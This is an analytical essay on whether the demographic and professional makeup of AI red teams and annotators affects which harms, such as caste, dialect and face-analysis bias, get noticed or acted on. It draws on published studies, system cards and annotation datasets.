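But crude tests for discrimination are easy to write. Some workers, who earned more by finishing more tasks, reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. Anyone can fill in that template without knowing anything about the group. The labels can't show whether the crowd would have recognised a politely worded slight in the summary of a job application.

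The crowd also missed two kinds of attack for reasons that probably had little to do with race or gender, as it seems to have lacked technical knowledge. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got harmful output by asking the model to play a malevolent character, but this kind of attack did not appear in the released dataset. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked the model to write malicious code, though its training had included some Python. They suggest that a crowd with more domain experts might have tried it.

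### Who wrote the rules

Google's conversation writers used their own judgement about which topics were sensitive. When trying to provoke unsafe replies, however, they had instructions to consult a definition of "unsafe" from the research team's safety rules. *LaMDA* describes that team as having "a wide variety of disciplinary, cultural and professional backgrounds" but includes no demographic table for it.

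The rules against unjust impacts list many characteristics, including caste, immigration status and veteran status, but not class, accent or region of origin. The listed characteristics are only examples, so an annotator could still object to a remark about a coastal accent, but would have to think of it unprompted.

The annotators had less discretion than the conversation writers because they judged replies against the rules. Google also asked four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning to judge 100 conversations, and used their answers to check the quality of the crowd's work. This is a sensible way to catch careless annotators, but an annotator who noticed something that all four specialists missed could also look careless.

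The most racially varied group involved in *LaMDA* had the least say over what counted as harm, and there are no published demographic figures for the people with the most say. Privacy may be the reason, since in a team of eight, a table that shows one disabled or non-binary member may identify that person to colleagues. A company could avoid this problem by publishing broader facts, such as how many countries its testers have lived in and which languages they speak.

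### What companies disclosed in 2026

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and testing. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that "expert humans and external testers" used a diverse set of approaches to find gaps in its safeguards. It describes the approaches as diverse but does not mention diversity among the testers. OpenAI also reports spending more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in units of one type of AI chip, on an automated search for ways around those safeguards. It gives no comparable figure for the human testing and does not say how many testers took part.

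Two months later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose overview mentions "adversarial human red-teaming" and internal and external jailbreak testing (attempts to get around a model's refusals). The company names one outside partner, the security firm Gray Swan, and describes the attacking models in some detail. It does not disclose the human testers' gender, race, country, language or education in either the overview or the section on jailbreaks.

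These omissions matter more for some tests than for others. According to its contents page, the GPT-5.6 card spends less than a page on bias, while its chapter on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons runs from page 32 to at least page 79. For much of the severe-risks chapter, a tester's skill in virology or computer security probably matters far more than whether they share a background with the victims. For bias, though, readers have very little evidence of whether the testers could have recognised a demeaning stereotype.

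Disclosure was also uneven before this. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues found that developers usually published the costs of crowd-based exercises, such as hourly pay, but not those of expert teams. Specific examples of harmful output were public in only three of the six cases. Most academic papers on red-teaming focus more on the type of risk and the method of attack than on who made up the team.

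Researchers who question testers directly have trouble recruiting a representative group. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to talk about their work with red-teaming datasets, and three agreed. Ren and colleagues recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then through those recruits' contacts, and reached people in a useful range of workplaces, including tech companies, universities, independent red-teaming firms and government projects. But people who accept such invitations may differ from those who don't, and people tend to recommend others like themselves, so we can't generalize from either study to all red teamers.

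### Varied in one way, alike in another

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people living in eight countries on three continents. All of them had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students, so most had probably taken similar courses despite the group's geographic diversity.

That shared training seems to have influenced what they looked for. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts. One described coverage as trying to reach the whole space of possible queries. That differs from covering harms, groups and situations, since a tester could try a million differently worded prompts and never include a coastal school. Nineteen also focused on single messages, though some harms only emerge over a longer conversation.

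Google's figures show that a group of testers can vary in race but be uniform in other respects. Suppose a company picks eight testers at random from a large pool with the same make-up as *LaMDA*'s conversation writers. If 14 percent of the pool is Hispanic, the chance of getting at least one Hispanic tester is 1 − 0.86⁸, or about 70 percent. Only 6 percent of the respondents had not finished college, so the chance of getting at least one such tester is 1 − 0.94⁸, or about 39 percent. None of the eight would live outside the United States, because nobody in the pool does.

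Eight American graduates of different races might be good at spotting racist remarks in American English but bad at spotting contempt for people who left school at 16. They might also not know which surnames indicate caste in India. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers define "diversity" in relation to the risks they want to examine, because the word is otherwise too vague to guide recruitment.

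Gillespie and colleagues worry that employers may rely unfairly on their few employees from minority groups to supply the missing perspective. Those employees might end up doing unpleasant work on top of their jobs, and colleagues might treat their silence as proof that an output is harmless. Companies also often send this kind of work to overseas vendors, whose staff have less job security and fewer protections. These workers may recognise a harm but hesitate to argue with the client about it.

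### What official guidance asks for

Feffer and colleagues reviewed public comments on red-teaming invited by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found that even companies with red-teaming experience wanted more concrete guidance. Many of the comments also called for including a range of viewpoints and stakeholders in evaluating AI systems.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about AI risk throughout a system's life, including diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and background. NIST's generative AI profile, a companion document from July 2024, says that the quality of red-teaming results is related to the team's background and expertise. It suggests that demographically and professionally varied teams can help find flaws in the different settings where people will use a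 system. Both documents are voluntary, and a company can follow them without disclosing who was on its team.

US federal policy has since moved away from this advice. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The revocation did not itself withdraw the NIST documents, but in July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Citations of the framework on this point should therefore name the edition. Another executive order that month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality for the language models that federal agencies buy, but it has no rule about who should test them.

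The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its Article 95 concerns voluntary codes of conduct. The article requires the EU's AI Office and the member states to facilitate these codes, and lists "inclusive and diverse development teams" and stakeholder participation among the things a code might cover. It refers to development teams in general, not specifically to red teams.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. It sets no requirement for the testers' demographic backgrounds, so a provider could comply with a homogeneous team.

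## When a harm was noticed late, had nobody seen it or had nobody acted?

D'Ignazio and Klein call Buolamwini's experience with face-analysis software "the privilege hazard in action". According to *The Power Chapter*, no coder, tester or user before her had identified such a problem "or even thought to look". A failure to look is only one of several possible reasons why a harm is noticed late.

Suppose a newspaper reveals that the invented hiring assistant marks down applicants from the coast. The testers may never have thought of region, which would fit privilege hazard. Or they may have thought of it but had too few coastal applications to test with, or instructions that covered only the characteristics in discrimination law. The company may have known about the bias and decided that a fix would cost too much, or a manager may have overruled a tester's warning. A tester from the coast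 would help most if nobody had thought of region, and probably not at all if the company had decided against a fix or a manager had overruled a warning.

These explanations can overlap. D'Ignazio and Klein treat missing data as an effect of privilege hazard, because people in dominant groups don't think to collect data on problems they don't have. That is plausible, but if so, we can learn little from a gap in the data until we find out what the people who built the dataset knew at the time.

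### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the labels for skin type.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
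|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a score between 88 and 94 percent. Testing by skin type could also mislead if the testers used only men's faces, since Face++ was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

Existing benchmarks made the failure easy to miss. In IJB-A, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4 percent of the people pictured. A program that got a third of them wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

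Researchers were checking face recognition for unequal accuracy across groups by 2002, when NIST tested commercial systems on roughly 120,000 images and found that women were harder to recognise than men. In NIST's 2006 test, algorithms from East Asia did better on Asian faces and Western algorithms did better on White faces. *Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012) describes both results and reports a new study of 102,942 police mug shots from Florida. All three commercial systems in that study did worst on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

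An FBI employee co-wrote the paper, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supported the research. So some people in US law enforcement knew about these gaps at least six years before *Gender Shades*. *Gender Shades* cites the paper, along with a 2015 NIST report that found gender classifiers did worse on women's faces.

D'Ignazio and Klein's claim holds up better if it is limited to gender classification, the task Buolamwini and Gebru audited. Klare and colleagues studied a different task, matching two photographs of the same person, and the program that prompted Buolamwini's research had failed at a third, detecting a face. NIST's 2015 report did test gender classification, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru describe their evaluation as the first to break down gender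 classification by sex and skin type together. A dark-skinned woman thought to do this, which fits the idea of privilege hazard.

Researchers can also measure an error without recognising the harm it could cause. Klare and colleagues proposed that police analysts choose an algorithm trained on the demographic group of the person in the photograph, and explained how this would help the analysts find matches. Buolamwini and Gebru were more concerned about people the police might wrongly accuse.

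Missing data explains only part of the gap in face recognition. When Klare and colleagues trained an algorithm on equal numbers from each racial group, it still did worse on Black faces than on White ones, as did two methods that don't learn from training data. The researchers concluded that some groups are inherently harder to recognise, and suggested that makeup might be one reason for women. Buolamwini and Gebru point instead to cameras, whose default settings often suit lighter skin.

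Later results make the gap look less inevitable. NIST found in 2019 that most face-recognition algorithms still performed differently across demographic groups (Deutscher Präventionstag, *Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*). But in searches for one face among many, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

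Narrow testing seems to have mattered as well. *A Meta-Analysis of Face Recognition Covariates* (Lui, Bolme and colleagues) covered 25 studies from a 12-year period, several of which reported effects of race or gender. Yet according to a 2011 NIST report, *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues), formal evaluations did not commonly consider how diverse a population was. Knowing about the problem did not guarantee a better test either, since Klare was also the lead author of the 2015 paper that introduced IJB-A, the benchmark with so few darker-skinned women.

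It is unclear what the three companies knew. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks and did not describe their training data. Microsoft warned only that its service "may not always be 100% precise". Some people in the field had thought to check for differences between groups, but perhaps nobody at these companies had, or perhaps somebody had checked and the company kept the results to itself.

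### Caste in OpenAI's models

In October 2025, the press reported caste bias in OpenAI's models. Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy in India, with Brahmins traditionally at the top and Dalits among the most oppressed. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to complete "The sewage cleaner is". The model often answered "Dalit", and when asked who was clever, it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin".

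In longer outputs, engineers and professors tended to have upper-caste surnames, while names associated with Dalits appeared alongside dirt and danger, or sometimes in an inspirational story about overcoming hardship. Anyone who knows what "Dalit" means can see what is wrong with the sewage answer. But an annotator who reads one inspirational story may take it as a compliment, and would need to read many to notice that Dalit characters are rarely ordinary professors.

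Researchers outside the company were already studying the problem. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) examined more than 7,200 stories that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote about life events in India. The model overrepresented dominant groups even when the prompts encouraged variety. The paper cites web pages accessed in July 2024, so this work was under way more than a year before the press reports. It also cites a case that California's civil rights agency brought against the technology company Cisco over alleged caste discrimination, so caste was already a known issue in Silicon Valley.

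Still, few people were testing for it. *DECASTE*, which introduced another test for caste bias, called the issue "critical and underexplored". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results on BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias. BBQ focuses on attitudes in the United States and has no category for caste, so a model could do well on it and still associate Dalits with sewage.

This is good evidence that the test was narrow, but it doesn't explain why. OpenAI's staff may not have thought of caste, which would fit privilege hazard. A workforce with many Indian engineers could still overlook caste if most of them came from dominant castes. But someone may instead have raised the subject and lost the argument about priorities.

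OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called India the company's second-largest market, so commercial indifference is not an obvious explanation. But government pressure may have affected what the company measured. A US executive order had made political bias a concern for companies selling to the federal government. About a week after the caste reports, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) covered OpenAI research that found 30 percent less political bias in GPT-5 than in previous models. The research shows that OpenAI could measure a subtle bias when it had a reason to. Its timing doesn't show that the company chose to study political bias over caste bias, because the work must have begun before the caste reports appeared.

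### Dialect prejudice

The 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues is a clearer example of developers testing for the wrong form of a harm. The study found that language models assigned lower-prestige jobs to speakers of African American English. The researchers adapted a method psychologists introduced in 1960, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two languages or accents. They showed the models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked about the writer of each. The prompts did not mention race.

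The models, which included GPT-4, were also more likely to convict hypothetical defendants who used African American English and to sentence them to death. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the models' overt statements about race without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

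So the developers had seen that their models could be racist, and had acted on it. They seem to have looked mainly for racist statements about Black people, so a model that passed their tests could still treat someone worse for writing "he be working". Privilege hazard might explain this choice, since someone whom landlords have turned away after hearing them on the phone would have reason to suspect bias against a dialect. Professional knowledge could also have raised that suspicion. One of the four authors, Sharese King, is a linguist who studies African American English.

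Even a Black tester who suspected the bias and asked GPT-4 for career advice in African American English would have received only one answer, with nothing to compare it with. The researchers detected the bias by comparing matched texts and counting the results over many pairs.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) applies a similar distinction to newer models. It compares questions that name a group with questions that only mention a characteristic associated with it. Some questions cannot be answered from the passage, and on these the researchers measured how far each model leaned towards the stereotype. A score of zero means no bias in either direction. When the questions only hinted at caste, open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.60, the highest average for any characteristic tested.

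The closed models did better but still showed some caste bias, with scores of 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both are small, inexpensive models, so their scores may not apply to the strongest models available in late 2026. Stating the caste outright in the question did not always help, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41 even then. When the passage contained the answer, caste bias was much weaker, at 0.14 or less.

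Researchers had published several warnings about caste before these results, so a complete lack of information is unlikely to explain the remaining bias. The bias may be difficult to remove. Test scores can't show whether a company tried to fix a problem and failed or never tried.

### How organisations lose a concern

Interviews with people who build and test AI can show what happens between noticing a problem and fixing it. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, including technology developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and people from civil society and business. The study separates harms nobody saw from harms nobody acted on more carefully than the three cases above allow, though it is not about red-teaming.

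Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify several ways a concern can get lost. People may not notice it, or they may notice it and decide that something else matters more. They may want to act but lack the money or authority, or they may pass the responsibility to somebody else. Even if the concern leads to a design feature, nobody may use or maintain it.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's example of an unperceived concern is an investigator, A, who looked for patterns in visa categories, travel histories and financial records. When they asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". They suggest that A's professional setting offered no ready way to think about the question. That is reasonable, but A may instead have understood the problem and preferred not to discuss it with a researcher.

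Other participants clearly saw a concern but did not act on it. One investigator, E, said that people who exploit others "have no right to privacy" and that always putting data protection first hindered the work. H, who worked on business software, said "we still need to drive revenue first". D wanted to spend time with the people who would use a tool for detecting forced labour, but lacked the resources and connections. L, a developer, thought ethical questions were for whoever applied the technology. More awareness of the harm would not have solved D's problem, and probably not H's.

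K, who also built tools for police and border agencies, raised worries about surveillance and biased data that A did not. K had an academic background and law enforcement experience, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people who had worked in more than one setting were especially likely to question their own assumptions. This suggests that a career can create a blind spot, as social advantage can, or help someone see past it. The researchers did not select participants by demographic characteristics, so they can't say how much race, gender or class mattered. They also interviewed no trafficking survivors, and they relied on participants' accounts of their work instead of observing it.

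In Ren and colleagues' study of red-teaming, 11 of the 17 interviewees described testing that began after the software had been built, and 4 described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the launch. The result is what the researchers call "organizational resistance", in which a company refuses to make a change that its own red team has shown to be necessary.

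In one example, a red team testing weather-prediction software found that it could get into the system and pause its sensors. Managers were amused at first by the team's fake disaster warnings and thought they might work as a social media promotion, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. The flaw affected the system's architecture, and the engineers defending the system had no way to fix it. This was a security flaw, not a harm to a particular group, but managers could respond the same way to a red team that reported a demeaning stereotype.

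Some of the other interviews describe something closer to privilege hazard. When Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. One said teenagers, another said people who easily believe others, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. Few had drawn on any research with users. One participant warned that testers who know how the developers trained a model become less creative, because they tend to look for faults in that process. This blind spot comes from working closely with the developers and could affect a tester of any background.

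Ren and colleagues report that women showed more awareness of harms related to fairness and that male colleagues sometimes dismissed such concerns. Only two of the 17 participants were women, so this can't establish a difference between the sexes. But it suggests that a harm may be noticed and still not acted on, because the tester who sees it has to persuade colleagues who don't. Red teamers were also often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

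Interview studies will tend to turn up many overruled warnings and few unseen harms, whatever the true proportions are, because people can describe a warning that their boss ignored but not a harm that never occurred to them.

### Why the cases can't give a rate

In all these cases, companies released systems with harms that outsiders later found. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because harms that testers catch before release seldom become public. Ren and colleagues note that publishing red-teaming results can damage a company's reputation. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a rare exception, which became public in 2018 only because people who knew of the project talked to reporters.

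Suppose one company catches 95 of the 100 harms in its system before release, and another catches 5 of 10. Outsiders then find the five harms each company missed, and newspapers run five stories about each company. The first company missed 5 percent of its harms and the second missed 50 percent, but nobody could work this out from the stories. The true rates would be higher if there were also harms that outsiders hadn't noticed.

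A tester from the affected group might still have missed a harm that a member of that group found after release, because a released product has far more users than testers. Suppose a million people from the coast use the hiring assistant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the bias. About 100 of them would notice it, but a red team of eight people from the coast, each with the same chance, would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Testers look harder than ordinary users, so their chances should be better, but the newspaper stories don't show how much better.

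Internal records could partly answer this question. A dated test plan would show whether anyone had planned to test for harms involving caste or dialect, and a bug report would show whether anyone had found the problem and who decided to leave it. If a company published such records for every harm it knew about, researchers could count how many of those harms its testers had missed. To attribute the misses to the testers' backgrounds, they would still need a comparison team with different backgrounds.

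## Do people outside a group judge harm to it as less serious?

People outside a group often judge harm to it as less serious, but usually only slightly. In several large datasets, women and Black annotators rate harmful content as slightly worse on average than men and White annotators do. Other datasets show no clear gap, and milder ratings are not always less accurate.

Researchers have mostly studied this by asking annotators from different groups to judge the same material. Other people wrote or elicited that material, so the results are about how people judge harm, not how well they find it.

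### Comments, conversations and images

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) compared three pools of American annotators: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African American identity, a third LGBTQ identity, and a third neither.

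The table shows the odds that the control pool applied a label, divided by the odds for each of the other pools. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control against African American pool | Control against LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
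| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ annotators called 10 percent of comments identity attacks, an odds ratio of 0.91 would mean the control pool did so for about 9 percent. The largest difference is for threats, but the pools differed strongly about threats on fewer than 1 percent of comments.

These figures average over all the comments, so they would understate a gap that appeared only in comments about the annotator's own group. Goyal and colleagues found that identity came up in 71 percent of the comments on which the pools strongly disagreed, compared with about half of those on which they agreed. But the disagreement ran in both directions, and outsiders sometimes objected to remarks that insiders found harmless. Among the comments that most divided the African American and control pools, the control pool judged 7.2 percent toxic and the African American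 pool 4.5 percent.

Recruitment may also have narrowed the gaps. A contractor chose the people who scored highest on a 50-question test and explained the right answer whenever a candidate got one wrong, so everyone began with much the same idea of toxicity.

Apart from STAR, a red-teaming exercise that matched some annotators to the group under attack, the evidence closest to red-teaming comes from two datasets of AI output that people deliberately provoked. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used conversations in which people tried to make Google's LaMDA chatbot say something unsafe. 104 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and annotators in the United States and India gave each of another 990 conversations 60 to 70 ratings. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item.

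*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both sets together. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Seventy percent of the 23 Black annotators rated this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White annotators.

Privilege hazard predicts this kind of gap, but the conversation isn't typical. Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration. Across all 1,340 conversations, race alone made no clear difference once they held gender, age and education constant. Combinations of characteristics mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to flag a conversation, while East Asian women were a little under half as likely as White men to flag one. A company that hired one "Asian woman" to represent all Asian women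 could get either result.

The other dataset, DIVE, covers images. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 annotators in 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The annotators rated 1,000 images from a public challenge to elicit unsafe pictures, together with the prompts that produced them. If 0.5 means no difference, the probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and that a Black annotator gave a higher score than a White annotator was 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest groups, it was only 0.503. The researchers favoured images that had already divided trained raters, so the gaps may be narrower on ordinary output.

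Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the same ratings in *Just a strange pic*. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators gave an average of 1.09 for how harmful they personally found the images, and White annotators gave 0.70. When asked how harmful other people would find them, they gave averages of 1.23 and 1.04, a gap about half as large. Annotators who aren't bothered by an image can still recognize that it will bother someone else, and a company that asks only for personal reactions will miss that information.

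If privilege hazard explains these gaps, they should shrink when the images are unrelated to the annotators' own group. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this. Every group thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves, but this difference was smaller for women than for men. Removing 350 sexual or gender-related images barely changed the contrast between women and men, from 0.155 to 0.140. Removing 200 images about race or nationality also barely changed the contrast between White and non-White annotators.

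That result fits poorly with privilege hazard. The women don't seem to have reacted mainly to pictures that demeaned women, and may have found unpleasant pictures of all kinds more harmful. But the test only roughly matches annotators to the harms that affect their group. It puts Black, Latino, South Asian and East Asian annotators into one group, although a South Asian annotator is an outsider to a stereotype about Black people. A violent picture may also trouble women for reasons related to their gender, even if nobody tagged it as being about gender.

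### How much does identity explain?

A few people with unusual ratings can make groups appear to differ. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, found that Black annotators rated the same Reddit comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed these ratings in *Who and What?* and found that no demographic characteristic had a clear effect of its own.

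Pei and Jurgens adjusted for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. The version of the dataset that Maurer and colleagues used has about 13,000 ratings from 262 people, or roughly 50 each. If three of the Black annotators took offence at nearly everything, Pei and Jurgens's method would treat their 150 harsh ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence, even though they came from only three people. Maurer and colleagues guarded against this mistake by giving each annotator a personal baseline.

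In a second dataset, on hate speech, they also found that no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. But their method, which they describe as conservative, pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have removed some real but modest differences along with the false ones.

Results for gender are particularly inconsistent. Goyal and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia comments in which women gave lower toxicity ratings than men, the reverse of the pattern in DIVE. Maurer and colleagues cite work by Laura Biester and others that found no gender difference.

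Attitudes often predict ratings better than demographic labels do. When Maurer and colleagues split a large international dataset in two, the importance annotators gave to protecting the vulnerable from harm was the only annotator characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both halves. They also describe a study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic, and posts in African American English as more toxic, than other annotators did.

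Some of these attitudes are less informative than they seem. In another dataset, the only characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three samples were whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. Both questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that the answers were almost certain to match the ratings.

Identity may still matter for particular material or in combination with other factors. Maurer and colleagues found hints that women gave higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. In the hate-speech dataset, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so an analysis of age alone would have missed both patterns.

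In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) studied how people rate bias in image search. Having experienced discrimination affected people's ratings, as did having friends or family in marginalised groups. Belonging to a marginalised race did not affect ratings in the way some other characteristics did. These results fit D'Ignazio and Klein's emphasis on lived experience better than they fit a demographic quota. The effect of friends and family also suggests people can pick up some of the relevant knowledge second-hand.

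Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts how individual annotators will rate offensive text. The model did about as well when given annotators' race, social media use and opinion of toxic content online as when given their full demographic information. A company might therefore learn as much from a few questions as from a long demographic form.

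In Homan and colleagues' chatbot data, race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in ratings. Phase made the largest difference, partly because the last phase contained more clearly unsafe conversations. Demographics alone therefore probably explain well under 28 percent.

### Why a real difference can predict so little

Even if the difference between Black and White annotators in DIVE is real, knowing an annotator's race barely helps predict their score. In a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one White annotator, the probability that the Black annotator gave the higher score is 0.57, counting ties as half, compared with 0.50 if neither group tended to score higher. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, race would account for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in scores among equal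 numbers of Black and White annotators.

If the average score of 100 Black annotators is compared with the average of 100 White annotators, individual differences mostly cancel out. Under the same assumptions, the Black average would be higher about 96 percent of the time. A company could therefore rely on this difference when comparing groups of this size, but not when choosing one annotator.

Averages can also hide large differences on a small share of conversations. If insiders' flag rate is 40 percentage points higher than outsiders' on 5 percent of conversations and the same on the rest, the average gap is only 2 points, even though who is judging matters a great deal for a conversation like the one about lynching.

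The DIVE dataset contains some signs that people outside a group judge harm to it as less serious. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Among the 450 images in the bias category, they found 24 to 28 such images each for Black, Latino and South Asian annotators, or about 6 percent of the category for each group. The images in DIVE were chosen partly because people disagreed about them.

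### More flags can mean worse judgement

An annotator may flag more content because they raise more false alarms, rather than because they are better at recognising harm. In DIVE, for example, some annotators treated a distorted face as a sign of pain or found it disturbing, when the image generator had just drawn it badly.

Psychologists separate sensitivity from threshold with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It compares how often a judge flags harmful cases with how often the same judge flags harmless ones:

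d′ = z(share of harmful cases flagged) − z(share of harmless cases flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. A judge who can't tell harmful cases from harmless ones has a d′ of 0.

Suppose several kinds of annotator each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless summaries from the invented hiring assistant.

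| Annotators | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Total flags | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 90% | 10% | 100 | 2.6 |
| Less sensitive outsiders | 70% | 10% | 80 | 1.8 |
| Stricter outsiders | 70% | 2% | 72 | 2.6 |
| Jumpy annotators | 95% | 60% | 155 | 1.4 |

The insiders' d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. The less sensitive outsiders flag harmless summaries as often as the insiders do but miss more of the harmful ones, so their d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. The stricter outsiders also miss 30 percent of the harmful summaries, but they rarely flag a harmless one. Their d′ is 0.52 + 2.05, or about 2.6, so they can tell the cases apart as well as the insiders can but want more evidence before they object. The jumpy annotators flag the most summaries and are the worst at telling harmful ones from harmless ones.

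A researcher who used only harmful summaries would see both groups of outsiders flag 70 percent and conclude that they had the same problem. But they need different remedies. If the company tells the stricter outsiders to flag anything doubtful, they can match the insiders. The same instruction could bring the less sensitive outsiders up to 90 percent of the harmful summaries, but they would then flag about 30 percent of the harmless ones as well. They need to learn what a polite rejection of a coastal applicant looks like. (These figures assume that the evidence in harmful and harmless cases follows bell curves of equal width.)

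A study needs both harmful and harmless cases to show whether groups differ in how well they distinguish the two or in how readily they call a case harmful. Both groups must judge the same cases, with enough people in each group and enough cases per person to separate group differences from individual ones. Researchers also need a way to establish which cases are harmful other than counting either group's ratings.

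Expert labels are one option, but experts may miss harms too. For 30 percent of the 350 conversations in DICES, Google's in-house safety experts chose "unsafe" while most of the crowd chose "safe". The reverse happened for only 4 percent. In DIVE, by contrast, trained policy raters rated as safe many images in the bias category that the more varied crowd considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues did not collect the policy raters' demographics, so they can't tell whether training or background explains the difference.

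Homan and colleagues offer the best evidence on how sensitive each group is to the severity of harm. Experts graded some of the chatbot conversations from benign to extreme, and the researchers estimated how much each group's ratings changed with those grades. The chance that an Indigenous annotator would flag a conversation rose 33 percentage points, from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones. For White annotators, it rose 11 points.

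A different threshold can produce a bigger rise in percentage points, but the statistical model accounts for this. It estimated a 99 percent probability that Indigenous annotators responded more strongly to severity than White annotators did, which suggests greater sensitivity if the experts graded the conversations correctly. However, only ten annotators were Indigenous, and the conversations covered many kinds of harm, not specifically harm to Indigenous people. No other racial group differed as clearly from White annotators.

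### How a majority vote erases a minority's judgement

An annotator who notices a harm may still have no effect on the final label, because companies often combine several ratings into one. Suppose five annotators judge the hiring assistant's remark that an applicant "may need coaching before client-facing work". The four from the capital see nothing wrong with it, the one from the coast flags it, and the company records it as harmless by majority vote. If this happens with 100 similar remarks, the finished dataset will omit all 100 of the coastal annotator's objections.

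The coastal annotator will also have disagreed with the majority 100 times, which can look like careless work. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement as one sign of an unreliable annotator, but they inspected the ratings by hand before removing anyone, which gives a thoughtful dissenter some protection. A company that relied on an automatic cut-off would remove the person it had hired for a different view.

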